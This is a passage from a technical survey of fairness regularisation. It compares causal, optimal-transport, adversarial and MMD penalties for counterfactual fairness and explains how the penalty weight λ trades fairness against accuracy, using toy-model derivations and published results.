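Russell and colleagues tested the method on the law school records and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica journalists had collected the Florida records to investigate COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk of reoffending. In both datasets the sensitive attribute was race, limited to Black and white people. The researchers trained on a random 80% of the data, tested on the other 20%, and averaged the results over five runs.

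For the law school grades, they used the additive-error and hidden-knowledge models from Kusner and colleagues. Only the additive-error model determines each student's counterfactual exactly. They used a linear predictor and considered values of λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10¹⁰. As ε decreased, the test error rose from near that of an ordinary model towards that of a constant prediction.

Russell and colleagues used the Florida records to train a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Both causal models had two hidden factors, juvenile and adult criminality, and differed only in whether the graph contained certain arrows. When δ was small, both predictors were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and their accuracy approached that of an unpenalised model as ε grew. With a larger δ, the neural network did better than the logistic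 regression, although the two were again equally accurate once ε reached 0.13 and δ was 0.5.

These experiments show that the method can reduce the gaps under two causal models at once, at some loss of accuracy. Russell and colleagues chose the smallest λ for which the condition held for 95% of individuals under both models. This is weaker than the definition as written, because one person in twenty could have a gap of any size. With δ = 0.5, even a person who meets the condition may have a gap above ε in half of their possible counterfactuals.

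### Objections to training on several models

The sharpest objection in the conference's published reviews of the paper by Russell and colleagues is that the developer has to specify every causal model completely. In their reply to the reviewers, Russell and colleagues had suggested that experts or causal discovery algorithms could supply the models. A reviewer answered that such algorithms almost never identify a single graph, let alone the equations. The method therefore helps a developer who has a few complete models and can't choose between them, but not one who has none.

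Another reviewer asked how to weight the models. The objective counts them equally, so including three variants of one expert's model would triple that expert's influence on training. A third reviewer wanted tests with many more than two or three models, partly because the counterfactuals depend heavily on how each model represents its hidden factors.

Álvarez's more basic objection, in *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026), is that work like this treats disagreement between causal models as a problem to remove, as though one model were true, when the models may express different views of the world. His example uses the German Credit data, which covers 1,000 loan applicants. Two simulated credit officers whose causal models differed by a single arrow disagreed on 21.7% of the loan decisions. The difference in approval rates between the groups was 0.594 for one officer and 0.170 for the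 other.

Changing one arrow produces a large disagreement between the models, which is a good reason to report the gaps under each model separately. But the criticism only partly applies to Russell and colleagues, whose method keeps each model's counterfactuals separate and looks for one predictor that is tolerable under all of them. A bank that employs both officers still needs one predictor, because it has to give each applicant a single answer.

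### Training on optimal-transport pairs

De Lara and colleagues used the same kind of objective without a causal model. They computed an optimal-transport plan between the groups in the training data, which assigns each person one or more weighted partners in the other group. The penalty is the weighted average of the squared differences between a person's prediction and those of their partners. They chose the square over the hinge because the square is smoother.

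They tested this on four datasets, with a binary sensitive attribute in each.

| Data | Prediction | Groups | People or places in training | In testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 32,724 | 16,118 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Black and white | 4,120 | 2,030 |
| Law School | First-year grade | Black and white | 13,109 | 6,458 |
| Communities and Crimes | Rate of violent crime | Communities at least half Black, and others | 1,335 | 659 |

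The models were logistic regressions for the yes-or-no outcomes and linear regressions for the others. De Lara and colleagues tried 11 values of λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10 and repeated everything ten times with new splits of the data. They computed a separate transport plan for the test data, so they measured fairness on pairs the model had not trained on.

Their main measure was a fairness rate, the share of test cases whose prediction is within ε of the predictions for at least 90% of their partners, by weight. For yes-or-no outcomes, ε was 0, so the decisions had to be identical. For regressions, ε was half the average difference between the outcomes of two random cases. This tolerance is quite generous. If the outcomes had a standard normal distribution, ε would be about 0.56, and a weak model whose predictions barely vary would pass easily.

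As λ increased, the fairness rate rose and accuracy fell, and the results were stable across the ten repeats. The predictions also tended to move closer to demographic parity. De Lara and colleagues expected this because they had proved that a predictor with no gaps on its transport pairs satisfies demographic parity, though the reverse need not be true. A baseline designed for demographic parity reached the same level of parity while losing less accuracy, but it improved counterfactual fairness less, except on the law school data. There it behaved much like a counterfactually fair predictor, probably because a linear model with two features and race has too few parameters to behave very differently.

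On the law school data, they also trained with transport pairs and then measured the penalty again using counterfactuals from the linear causal model. The two curves were almost identical at every λ. The predictions were still far from constant, so shrinkage does not explain the result. However, this is an easy test, because their theory implies that transport pairs match the true counterfactuals in a linear causal model of this kind.

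This method is less practical for large models, which usually train on small random batches. It would need a new transport plan for each batch, and the batches would have to be large enough for sensible pairings.

### What the consistency result establishes

Unlike Russell and colleagues, De Lara and colleagues prove that their training procedure is statistically consistent. As the amount of training data grows, the value of the full objective for the trained predictor, measured on the whole population, converges with probability one to the lowest value that any predictor in the class can reach. The proof requires several conditions:

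- The optimal-transport plan for squared distance between each pair of groups is unique.
- The features, the outcomes and the predictor's weights are all bounded.
- The predictor is linear in its weights, and within each group the inputs it builds from the features change at a limited rate as the features change.
- The prediction loss also changes at a limited rate as the weights change.

If the objective has a single minimum, both in the sample and in the population, the weights converge as well.

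Most of these conditions are standard in learning theory, but the linearity requirement excludes neural networks. The theorem also concerns transport pairs, and whether these are the right counterfactuals depends on the separate causal conditions for optimal transport.

Under the theorem, the objective reaches its minimum, but the gap may not reach zero. For example, in the toy model with the squared penalty and λ = 0.5, the best linear predictor is X − ⅔A when U is cut off at some large value to keep the data bounded. With unlimited data, training converges to this predictor, which leaves every person with a gap of two thirds.

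## Penalties on distributions, latent variables and direct effects

The penalties in the last section compare two predictions for the same person, so they need a counterfactual record for everyone. Other penalties measure, for example, the effect of switching A while the other features stay fixed, or the distance between two distributions of predictions. Most are easier to compute than the counterfactual gap, and one is meant to match the definition of counterfactual fairness more closely. All of them can reach zero, some while every person still has a large counterfactual gap.

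### The controlled direct effect

In *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), of the credit-reporting company Experian, penalise the controlled direct effect. This is the change in the expected outcome when A switches and every other feature keeps its recorded value. With A coded as 0 or 1, and no hidden common causes, it equals

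$$\mathrm{CDE}(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=1,X=x]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=0,X=x].$$

They call a model counterfactually fair if it has not learned this effect. This requirement differs from the one Kusner and colleagues defined under the same name. In the toy model, the predictor X has no direct effect because it ignores A, yet it keeps its full gap of 2 because X carries the bias. The fair predictor X − A has a direct effect of size 2 because it subtracts A's contribution. Direct effects therefore rank the two predictors in the reverse order of their counterfactual fairness, as full leakage did.

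Di Stefano and colleagues leave A out of the inputs, which removes its direct effect on the prediction. Their penalty addresses the other features, which can act as proxies for A. Suppose that assessors in the toy model add a point for members of one group and subtract a point for members of the other, so that Y = X + A. The best linear predictor from X alone is then 1.5X. The extra 0.5 arises because X is correlated with A, so the model picks up part of A's direct effect on Y through X. The penalty is meant to bring the weight on X back to 1, which would cut the gap from 3 to 2.

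Training takes four steps:

1. Estimate each person's propensity score b, the probability that A = 1 given their other features.
2. Regress the recorded outcome on b and A to estimate the direct effect at each value of b. Take half of this effect away from one group's outcomes and add half to the other's. The result is a "fair target", whose regression on powers of b has coefficients γₖ.
3. At each training iteration, regress the model's current predictions on b and A. Call the coefficients αₖ for the powers of b and βₖ for the terms that involve A.
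4. Update the model using the prediction loss, weighted by 1 − λ, plus λ times the penalty

$$R=\sum_{k\ge 1}\mathbf{1}\big[|\alpha_k|>|\gamma_k|\big](\alpha_k-\gamma_k)^2+\sum_{k\ge 0}\beta_k^2 .$$

The propensity score keeps the computation manageable, because each regression uses one number per person instead of dozens of features. However, the method assumes that the direct effect is roughly the same for everyone with the same score. The β terms may also have little effect. Among people with the same propensity score, the predictions of a model that doesn't use A should not depend on A. If b is accurate and the regression is flexible enough, the β terms are therefore zero from the start, and the penalty comes from the α terms.

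When the penalty is zero, the predictions show no direct effect on average at each propensity score, but any effect that passes through the features is still permitted. Di Stefano and colleagues accept this because they expect the developer to choose only features that are relevant and do not measure anything discriminatory. In a financial application with race as A, they would allow income but not the race of the applicant's mother. They cite the 1973 admissions dispute at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate overall because they applied to more competitive departments. The approach makes sense if everyone agrees that effects through such features are legitimate. It can't correct a distorted feature, such as the test result in the toy model.

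They tested the penalty on the Adult income records, with gender as A, and on a private credit dataset of 71,809 customers, divided into people over 50 and younger people. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. The figures show the change as λ rose from 0 to its highest value.

| Data and model | Accuracy (Adult) or precision (credit) | Difference between groups in positive predictions |
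|---|---|---|
| Adult, XGBoost | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Credit, XGBoost | 0.96 → 0.89 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

None of these numbers is a counterfactual gap. A simulation with 100,000 people shows the penalty's effect better. Two of its 16 features depended on A but had no effect on the outcome, and the penalty drove their weights towards zero. Four others depended on A and affected the outcome. Their weights shrank only until they roughly equalled those of the features unrelated to A, as they do in the process that generated the data. Switching A would therefore still change the predictions through those four features, as Di Stefano and colleagues intend.

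### Choosing which paths are unfair

A developer who objects to some indirect effects can penalise those as well. In *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020) use the example of hiring for a physically demanding job. They treat gender's direct effect on the decision and its effect through the applicant's number of children as unfair, but not its effect through physical strength.

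An earlier method penalised the average effect along the unfair paths, but large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Chikahara and colleagues instead want to limit the probability that a person's decision changes when A switches along those paths. Nobody observes both decisions for one person, so the data do not determine this probability. The overall approval rate under each setting of A is easier to estimate, by reweighting the people in the data. If the two rates are p₀ and p₁, their penalty is

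$$G=p_1(1-p_0)+(1-p_1)\,p_0 ,$$

which would be the probability of two different decisions if the two were independent. They prove that the true probability is never more than 2G.

Unlike most penalties, this one guarantees fairness for individuals when it reaches zero, if the estimated rates are right. But G is zero only if both rates are 0 or both are 1, so everyone must receive the same decision. A classifier that approves half of all applicants based only on their background factors is perfectly fair, yet it has G = 0.5 and an upper bound of 1, the same as a classifier that approves half of them and reverses every decision when A switches.

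On the Adult data, accuracy fell from 83.2% without a penalty to 75.2% with one. Roughly three quarters of the people in the dataset have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would do about as well. Chikahara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, which seems to understate it for this dataset. On the German credit data, accuracy fell from 81% to 75%.

### Removing A from the latent variable

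The adversarial method from *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, by Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, has two stages, and only the second trains the predictor. The first trains the generator described earlier, in which an adversary tries to recover A from the latent variable u. The encoder and decoder minimise

$$\text{reconstruction error}+\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\psi}(a\mid u)\big],$$

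plus a term that keeps u close to a standard normal distribution. The adversary p_ψ maximises the same objective. The two sides take turns, one update each on the same batch of people.

If the adversary can do no better than guess A from u, then u contains no information about A that this adversary can detect. This result describes the generator and doesn't constrain the predictor. A latent variable can also be independent of A without being the person's true background factor, as in the earlier example of the absolute value of X.

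The predictor h has its own penalty in the second stage:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(\tilde{x})-h(x'))^2\big].$$

Here the encoder draws a latent variable u from the person's record. The decoder then uses u to draw two records, x̃ with the person's own value of A and x′ with another value a′. The penalty compares x̃ with x′, so the person's real record x does not appear in it. If the decoder rebuilds records exactly, x̃ equals x and the penalty is the average squared counterfactual gap. If the decoder is poor, the two generated records could receive equal predictions while the real person receives a different one.

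When A is continuous, such as a driver's age, the developer must also choose which values of a′ to try. Grari and colleagues draw them uniformly from the possible range, because drawing them from the data would neglect rare ages. In a second version, another adversary searches for the values at which each person's predictions differ most. On crime data from American communities, the second version cut the measured violation from 0.0154 to 0.0076, with slightly lower prediction error.

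They measured fairness on real data using counterfactuals from their own adversarial generator, and this favours a predictor trained on that generator. Their simulated car-insurance data provide a stricter test because the true counterfactuals are known. The data describe 5,000 customers with hidden traits such as aggressiveness and inattention, and A is the customer's age. The table shows average squared differences between logits for the yes-or-no task and between predicted costs for the continuous task.

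| Task and training | Prediction performance | Measured violation | True violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, no penalty | 99.5% accuracy | 0.1426 | 0.1838 |
| Yes-or-no, penalty with MMD generator | 99.3% accuracy | 0.0893 | 0.1557 |
| Yes-or-no, penalty with adversarial generator | 93.2% accuracy | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |
| Continuous, no penalty | 0.454 squared error | 0.2490 | 1.1248 |
| Continuous, penalty with adversarial generator | 0.572 squared error | 0.0014 | 0.2013 |

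The adversarial generator did much better than the one based on MMD, and the penalty removed most of the true violation in both tasks. But in the continuous task, the true violation was still about 140 times the measured one. Changing age moved the predictions by about 0.45 (root mean square), compared with 0.04 when measured with the generator's counterfactuals. The adversary also left some dependence between u and age, reducing it from 0.95 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 (independence) to 1 (complete dependence).

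### Are paired differences only a proxy?

In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, Kher and colleagues argue that existing penalties are only proxies for counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires two distributions of predictions to be equal, but earlier methods, they say, compare only the means. Their example is a pair of normal distributions that both have mean 0 but have variances of 1 and 2.

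They penalise the squared maximum mean discrepancy instead. If z and z′ are independent draws from a person's actual distribution of predictions, and w and w′ are independent draws from the counterfactual one, this is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(w,w')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,w)].$$

The kernel k measures how similar two predictions are. Kher and colleagues use k(s, t) = 1/√(ρ + (s − t)²), where ρ is a constant. With a suitable kernel such as this one, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

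Their point about means is correct, but it does not apply to the penalty that Grari and colleagues use, which averages the squared differences within pairs. Squared differences cannot cancel out, so if their average is zero, the predictions in every pair are equal and the two distributions match. To compare the three measures, suppose that uncertainty about someone's background factors makes their actual prediction +1 or −1 with equal probability. The MMD figures use ρ = 1.

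| Counterfactual prediction | Difference in means | Average squared paired difference | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same as the actual one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Always the opposite of the actual one | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Comparing means misses both problems. The MMD detects the second case but not the third, where switching A reverses the prediction every time. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a similar case to show that equal distributions do not imply equal outcomes. The third case still satisfies the definition of counterfactual fairness, which requires only equal distributions. The MMD therefore matches the definition more closely than the paired penalty, which is stricter.

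If the predictor uses only the recorded features and A, and the generator reproduces the person's record exactly, the actual prediction is a single number, so the third case cannot arise. But Kher and colleagues' generator produces new versions of both the actual and the counterfactual record, with separate random noise, so in practice the predictions for the "actual" record can vary.

MMD has an advantage when the draws are not properly paired, because the MMD between two identical distributions is zero however much they vary. The average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution, however, is twice the variance. So if the decoder adds independent noise to x̃ and x′, a perfectly fair predictor can still have a positive paired penalty, which training can lower only by making the predictions vary less.

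Evidence from biology also suggests that kernels can detect effects that simpler measures miss. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes attempts to separate a cell's tissue of origin from its other characteristics. When tissue affected only the variance of the data, a covariance penalty failed at every strength. Adding a kernel penalty worked at a moderate weight, but the combination failed at ten times that weight.

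### How Kher and colleagues train and test their method

The first stage of their method fits two neural networks, one that generates features from A and random noise, and one that infers the noise from a person's record. Training fits the observed data and also pushes the counterfactuals, pooled over everyone, to match the real distribution of the group they are meant to belong to. The developer can add a term that keeps counterfactuals close to the original records, for cases where the data allow several answers. In the toy example, model 1 and model 2 would both match the group's distribution, and the closeness term would favour model 1 for the same reason that optimal transport does.

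The second stage trains the predictor in three steps:

1. For each person, sample several alternative values of A.
2. For each value, draw several sets of background noise and generate actual and counterfactual versions of the person.
3. Compute the squared MMD between the two sets of predictions, average it over people and values, and add it to the prediction loss with weight λ.

If the averaged penalty is exactly zero with unlimited draws, then under the generator's model each person's two distributions match for the values of A that the sampling covers. With only a few draws per person, the estimate is noisy.

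The evidence that the new penalty works better is thin. Kher and colleagues used two datasets, the simulated insurance data and the crime records, and the crime test set had only 200 communities. They trained predictors at several values of λ, plotted accuracy against fairness, fitted a straight line for each penalty and compared the areas under the lines. They measured fairness with their own MMD score, which they had trained one of the two competing predictors to minimise. They compared the penalties only on counterfactuals from their own generator, so the experiment does not show whether neural causal models produce better counterfactuals than the adversarial method.

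Comparing areas is itself a doubtful method. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) decided against it for their experiments in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* because methods cover different ranges of accuracy and fairness, which makes the areas misleading. The theoretical case for MMD with unpaired draws is sound, but these results do not establish that it leaves smaller counterfactual gaps.

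### Comparing groups of real people

Some penalties compare predictions for real members of each group instead of using generated counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses MMD for this comparison. A marginal penalty compares the groups as a whole, while a conditional penalty compares members with the same outcome. The causal structure determines which is appropriate. On simulated data in which the outcome caused the features, the best conditional penalty reduced the share of predictions flipped by a counterfactual change to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best marginal penalty.

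Those rates are low, but the researchers could measure them because their experiments let them make the change and count the flips. The penalty alone would not have revealed the rates. In the toy example, X − A has the same standard normal distribution in both groups under both models, so a penalty that compares the groups is zero under either model. But the gap for X − A is 0 for everyone under model 1 and about 1.6 on average under model 2.

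Fawkes and Evans prove that this problem is general. A counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy certain independence conditions, but no set of such conditions limits how often a predictor's predictions change when A changes. If a lender approves 50% of applicants in each group, the share whose decision would stay the same if A changed could be anything from 0 to 100%. The range is narrower if the lender approves 10% of each group. Their formula then implies that at least 80% of decisions stay the same, because there are too few approvals for more people to switch.

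### A regulariser that shrinks without the disparity shrinking

One way to make group penalties more demanding is to compare people who are alike in other respects. Conditional demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of A among people with the same value of a legitimate feature L, such as income. Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves half of all men and half of all women, but whose approval rate at every income level is 20 percentage points higher for men. The overall rates are equal because the women in the example have higher incomes. Generali Lince and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, counterfactual fairness is conditional demographic parity with the latent variable in place of income.

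The leading penalty for this purpose was DCFR, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020. It trains a representation Z of each person's features, from which the model then makes its predictions. Ghassemi and colleagues show that its regulariser (another word for a penalty) equals

$$R=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P(A=1\mid Z,L)-P(A=1\mid L)\big)_+\Big],$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. It measures how much Z improves a guess about someone's group, whereas the disparity is the difference between the groups' predictions. If R is exactly zero, Z is independent of A given L, and so is every prediction made from Z. If R is merely small, the disparity can still be large.

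In a loan example with no legitimate feature, let Z be the approval decision and r the share of applicants who are men, and suppose that men have the higher approval rate. The formula then reduces to r(1 − r) times the difference between the two groups' approval rates.

| Share of men | Approval rate, men | Approval rate, women | Disparity | Regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
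| 90% | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 99% | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The women's treatment is the same in each row, but the regulariser falls by a factor of 25. When nearly all applicants are men, "man" is already a good guess, and knowing the decision can't improve it much. In this example, a developer could correct for this by dividing by r(1 − r). With many income levels, the factor differs from one level to the next, and if Z is continuous it also depends on how common each value of Z is. The model can then enlarge any remaining difference, since a steep function of Z turns a small shift between the groups into a large one. An adversary trained to recover A from a latent variable has a similar weakness, because the latent variable can't improve its guesses much when one group is very small.

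Ghassemi and colleagues propose two penalties that directly measure the distance between the groups' predictions. FairLeap computes an optimal-transport distance at each level of L and averages the results, while FairBiT combines the levels through a nested transport problem. The researchers tested both on four datasets, including Adult and the law school records, with ten runs for each setting. Each penalty offered some of the best available combinations of fairness and accuracy on all four datasets under the disparity measure that matches it. DCFR did so only on the law school records, and only under one of the two measures. Developers using FairLeap still have to decide how to weight the levels, which affects whom the penalty protects. If each level counts in proportion to its population, a large disparity at an income level that contains most of the men but few of the applicants adds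 little to the penalty, so FairLeap also lets developers weight all levels equally.

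## Setting the weight of the penalty

The penalty weight λ sets how much fairness violations count relative to prediction error. Its value can't be interpreted on its own, because the loss and the penalty often have different units. A λ of 1 could penalize violations heavily on one dataset and have almost no effect on another.

The scale of λ also depends on the form of the objective. Di Stefano and colleagues weight the loss by 1 − λ and the penalty by λ, so their λ runs from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as leaving the loss unweighted and weighting the penalty by λ/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty weight of 1, and 0.95 to 19.

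### The toy model at every weight

In the toy model, X = U + A and the historical score is Y = X. Take any linear predictor f = wX + vA and write s = w + v. Then f = wU + sA, so w is the weight on the background factor and s is the total effect of A. Because U and A are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1,

$$\text{mean squared error}=(1-w)^2+(1-s)^2,\qquad \text{gap}=2|s|.$$

The error is lowest at w = s = 1, which gives the biased predictor X. The gap is zero only at s = 0. Since the penalty depends only on s, the best w is 1 at every λ.

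With the squared gap as the penalty, training minimises (1 − s)² + 4λs². Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 1/(1 + 4λ). With the absolute gap, training minimises (1 − s)² + 2λ|s|, which gives s = 1 − λ for λ up to 1 and s = 0 for larger λ.

| λ | Gap, squared penalty | Error, squared penalty | Gap, absolute penalty | Error, absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.25 |
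| 1 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0 | 1 |

Both penalties give the same trade-off curve, on which a gap of g comes with an error of (1 − g/2)². They differ only in which λ produces each point on the curve. Halving the gap from 2 to 1 raises the error by 0.25, and removing the rest raises it by another 0.75.

### Exact and inexact penalties

A penalty is exact if, for some finite λ, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained problem. In the toy model, the absolute penalty is exact, with a threshold of λ = 1, and the squared penalty is inexact.

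The difference comes from the slope of each penalty near zero. As we raise s slightly from the fair predictor, the error falls at a rate of 2. The absolute penalty rises at a rate of 2λ, so once λ reaches 1, raising s no longer lowers the objective. The squared penalty is flat at s = 0, so a small enough amount of unfairness always lowers the objective, however large λ is.

*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) makes this argument in general form. A smooth penalty has zero slope wherever the violation is zero, since that is its minimum. If the penalty were exact, the loss would also need to have zero slope at the constrained solution, which is rarely true when the constraint reduces accuracy.

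Using absolute values does not always make a penalty exact. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) relies on a constraint qualification. Roughly, near the solution, the violation must grow at a nonzero rate as soon as the predictor moves away from the constraint. The requirement "gap² = 0" fails this condition, although it describes the same predictors as "gap = 0". The absolute value of gap² is still gap², which is the inexact squared penalty.

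Many penalties for counterfactual fairness are inexact for this reason. De Lara and colleagues use squared gaps. Kher and colleagues chose the squared MMD over the MMD because it is smooth and easier to optimise, but it is also flat at zero.

Exact penalties are also hard to use in practice, because nobody knows the threshold in advance and the kink at zero is awkward for gradient-based methods. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) describes a compromise penalty that is quadratic for small violations and linear for larger ones, but it guarantees only that the violation will be below a chosen size. In the toy model, smoothing the absolute penalty this way for gaps below 0.1 leaves a gap of 0.095 at λ = 1.

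### When a penalty changes the best decision

A penalty can also have no effect at any weight. Suppose the toy outcome is U instead of the historical score. The most accurate predictor is then X − A, which has no gap, so it remains the best choice for every λ.

Finocchiaro (2024), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, proves a result for models that choose among a finite number of decisions. Under mild conditions, adding a penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged for every possible population only if the penalty alone would favour the same decisions as the loss, or if it never favours any decision over another. Demographic parity penalties meet neither condition, because treating everyone identically achieves parity whatever the outcomes are.

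Finocchiaro's example has two people from different groups. If their chances of repaying a loan are 30% and 60%, a lender who minimises mistakes rejects the first and approves the second. With a penalty of 1 for different decisions, and the form of the objective in which λ runs from 0 to 1, the lender's decisions stay the same until λ reaches 1/11, or about 0.09. Above that, the best choice is to reject both, so the second person loses the loan and the first gains nothing. A developer who tried only smaller weights would conclude that the penalty did nothing.

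In Finocchiaro's tests on real data, the effect of the penalty weight λ differed between datasets. In German lending records, 72.8% of people aged 25 or over and 57.8% of younger people had the favourable outcome. Both rates are above one half, so the typical member of each group gets the same decision without a penalty, and changing λ made no significant difference. In heart disease data, the rates for the two sexes were 75% and 44.9%, on opposite sides of one half, and accuracy tended to fall once λ exceeded 0.3.

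### Grids and trade-off curves

Developers usually choose λ by training one model for each value on a grid. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) uses 20 values from 0 to 0.95 and explains that tuning λ objectively is often impossible because accuracy and fairness conflict. It keeps only the Pareto-optimal models, which are those that no other model beats on one measure while at least matching them on the other. These models form a trade-off curve that shows how much accuracy is lost at each level of fairness, and someone still has to choose a point on it.

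*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) suggests dividing the unpenalised model's validation loss by its penalty to get a first guess at the range for λ. This makes the two terms similar in size, but it isn't chosen to reach any particular level of fairness. In the toy model the unpenalised error is 0, so the suggested λ is 0. If the historical score also contained random noise with variance 1, unrelated to fairness, that noise alone would raise the suggested λ for the squared penalty to 1/4, which leaves a gap of 1.

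A grid should cover several orders of magnitude because changes in λ often have uneven effects. In *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, small weights barely changed the fairness measures, while larger ones changed them substantially. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude to train a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The 14 smallest weights left the average between about 50% and 54%, the six largest raised it to 75% or more, and none came close to 70%.

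Both *Decision-centric fairness* and *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* tune the other training settings, such as network size, at λ = 0 and then keep them fixed. This saves computation and isolates the effect of λ. But those settings may suit penalised models less well, so the resulting curve can exaggerate how much performance is lost by making the model fairer.

### Searching for a fairness target

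With a fairness target, the usual rule is to take the smallest λ that meets it on validation data, as Russell and colleagues do. The search can be quick because, when training works perfectly, raising λ never raises the penalty on the training data. To see this, let L₁ and R₁ be the loss and penalty of the best model at λ₁, and L₂ and R₂ those of the best model at a larger weight λ₂. Each model is best at its own weight, so

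$$L_1+\lambda_1R_1\le L_2+\lambda_1R_2,\qquad L_2+\lambda_2R_2\le L_1+\lambda_2R_1 .$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses gives R₂ ≤ R₁.

*OmniFair* (2021), which presents a system for group fairness, starts at λ = 1 and doubles λ until the model meets the target. In the toy model with the squared penalty and a target gap of 0.1, the gaps at λ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 0.4, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.06. The right value therefore lies between 4 and 8, and repeatedly halving that interval leads to 4.75.

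Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, replace the numerical target with statistical tests. Their penalty is the squared difference between the average causal effects of A on the predictions and the values those effects should have. At each step they train a model with λ at the midpoint of the current interval and test on separate data whether the effects match those values. If any test finds a difference, they continue the search in the upper half of the interval, and otherwise in the lower half.

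Passing such a test does not show that an effect is zero, because a test on a small dataset can miss a sizeable one. Their squared penalty is inexact, so when it reduces accuracy, some effect remains at every λ. The chosen weight therefore depends on how much data the tests use. For the toy model, a standard 5% test on 1,000 people would stop detecting the effect at around λ = 4, where the gap is about 0.12. With 100,000 people, it would keep detecting the effect until around λ = 40.

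A model that meets the target on validation data may miss it on other data. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, trained penalised networks on 32 simulated datasets with a limit on the difference between two groups' average predictions. They chose λ on validation data, yet with their larger batches 11 models broke the limit on test data. In seven of these, the difference was at least about seven times the limit. Picking the smallest weight that passes makes such failures more likely, because it favours models that passed by luck. Developers can reduce the problem by aiming below the real target and checking the final model on a third set of data.

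Troxell and colleagues also predicted the wages of 1,200 employees under ten fairness constraints.

| λ | Constraints met | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |

Most of the loss in accuracy had already happened at λ = 1, before the model met any additional constraint.

### Targets that no weight reaches

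For some problems, no λ gives the desired level of fairness. Ramirez and colleagues prove this for an example in which the loss is cos x and the violation is sin x, with x between 0 and π/2. The trade-off curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so the weighted sum of loss and violation is always smallest at one end of the curve. Every λ below 1 gives the largest possible violation, and every λ above 1 gives no violation but the highest possible loss, so no λ gives a violation of, say, 0.5.

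A hinge penalty with the target as its tolerance solves this problem. With a target of 0.5, it gives the right answer for every λ above about 1.73. It also makes λ easier to choose in the toy model, where any λ of at least 0.75 produces a gap of 0.5, while the absolute penalty requires λ to be exactly 0.75. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism, which concerns adding the constrained quantity itself to the loss.

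They recommend letting λ change during training. After each step, the algorithm raises λ if the violation is above the target and lowers it if below. In the classification test above, this method hit the 70% target for 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Each run took about 5% longer, but a developer needs fewer runs. The method can oscillate, however, and meeting a target on the training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data.

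### What goes wrong at large weights

Setting λ very high to avoid too weak a penalty is risky, because heavily penalised models often end up close to a constant predictor, which has no counterfactual gap. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) found that models moved towards a constant as λ increased, since a constant minimised all of the paper's fairness penalties. Kher and colleagues expect the same for counterfactual fairness as λ tends to infinity.

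With a very large λ, perfect training approaches the most accurate predictor with no violation, which need not be a constant. In the toy model this is X − A, with an error of 1. The constant 0 is the best linear choice only if the model cannot use A. The predictor is then wX, its gap is 2|w|, and the absolute penalty gives w = 1 − λ/2 until λ reaches 2. For λ ≥ 2 the model predicts 0 for everyone, with an error of 2. Plotting the best constant predictor next to the trade-off curve, as De Lara and colleagues do, helps identify penalised models that have learned nothing useful because they are no more accurate than the constant.

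Imperfect training can also produce near-constant models. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. If the steps are too large, each one overshoots by more than the last. In the toy model with the squared penalty, the largest safe step size is about 0.38 at λ = 0 but only 0.0012 at λ = 100. Smaller steps prevent this but make learning slow. Starting from w = v = 0, 100 steps of size 0.001 produce roughly 0.1(X − A). The gap of this model is below 0.01, but its error is about 1.8, close to that of the constant. More training would bring it near X − A.

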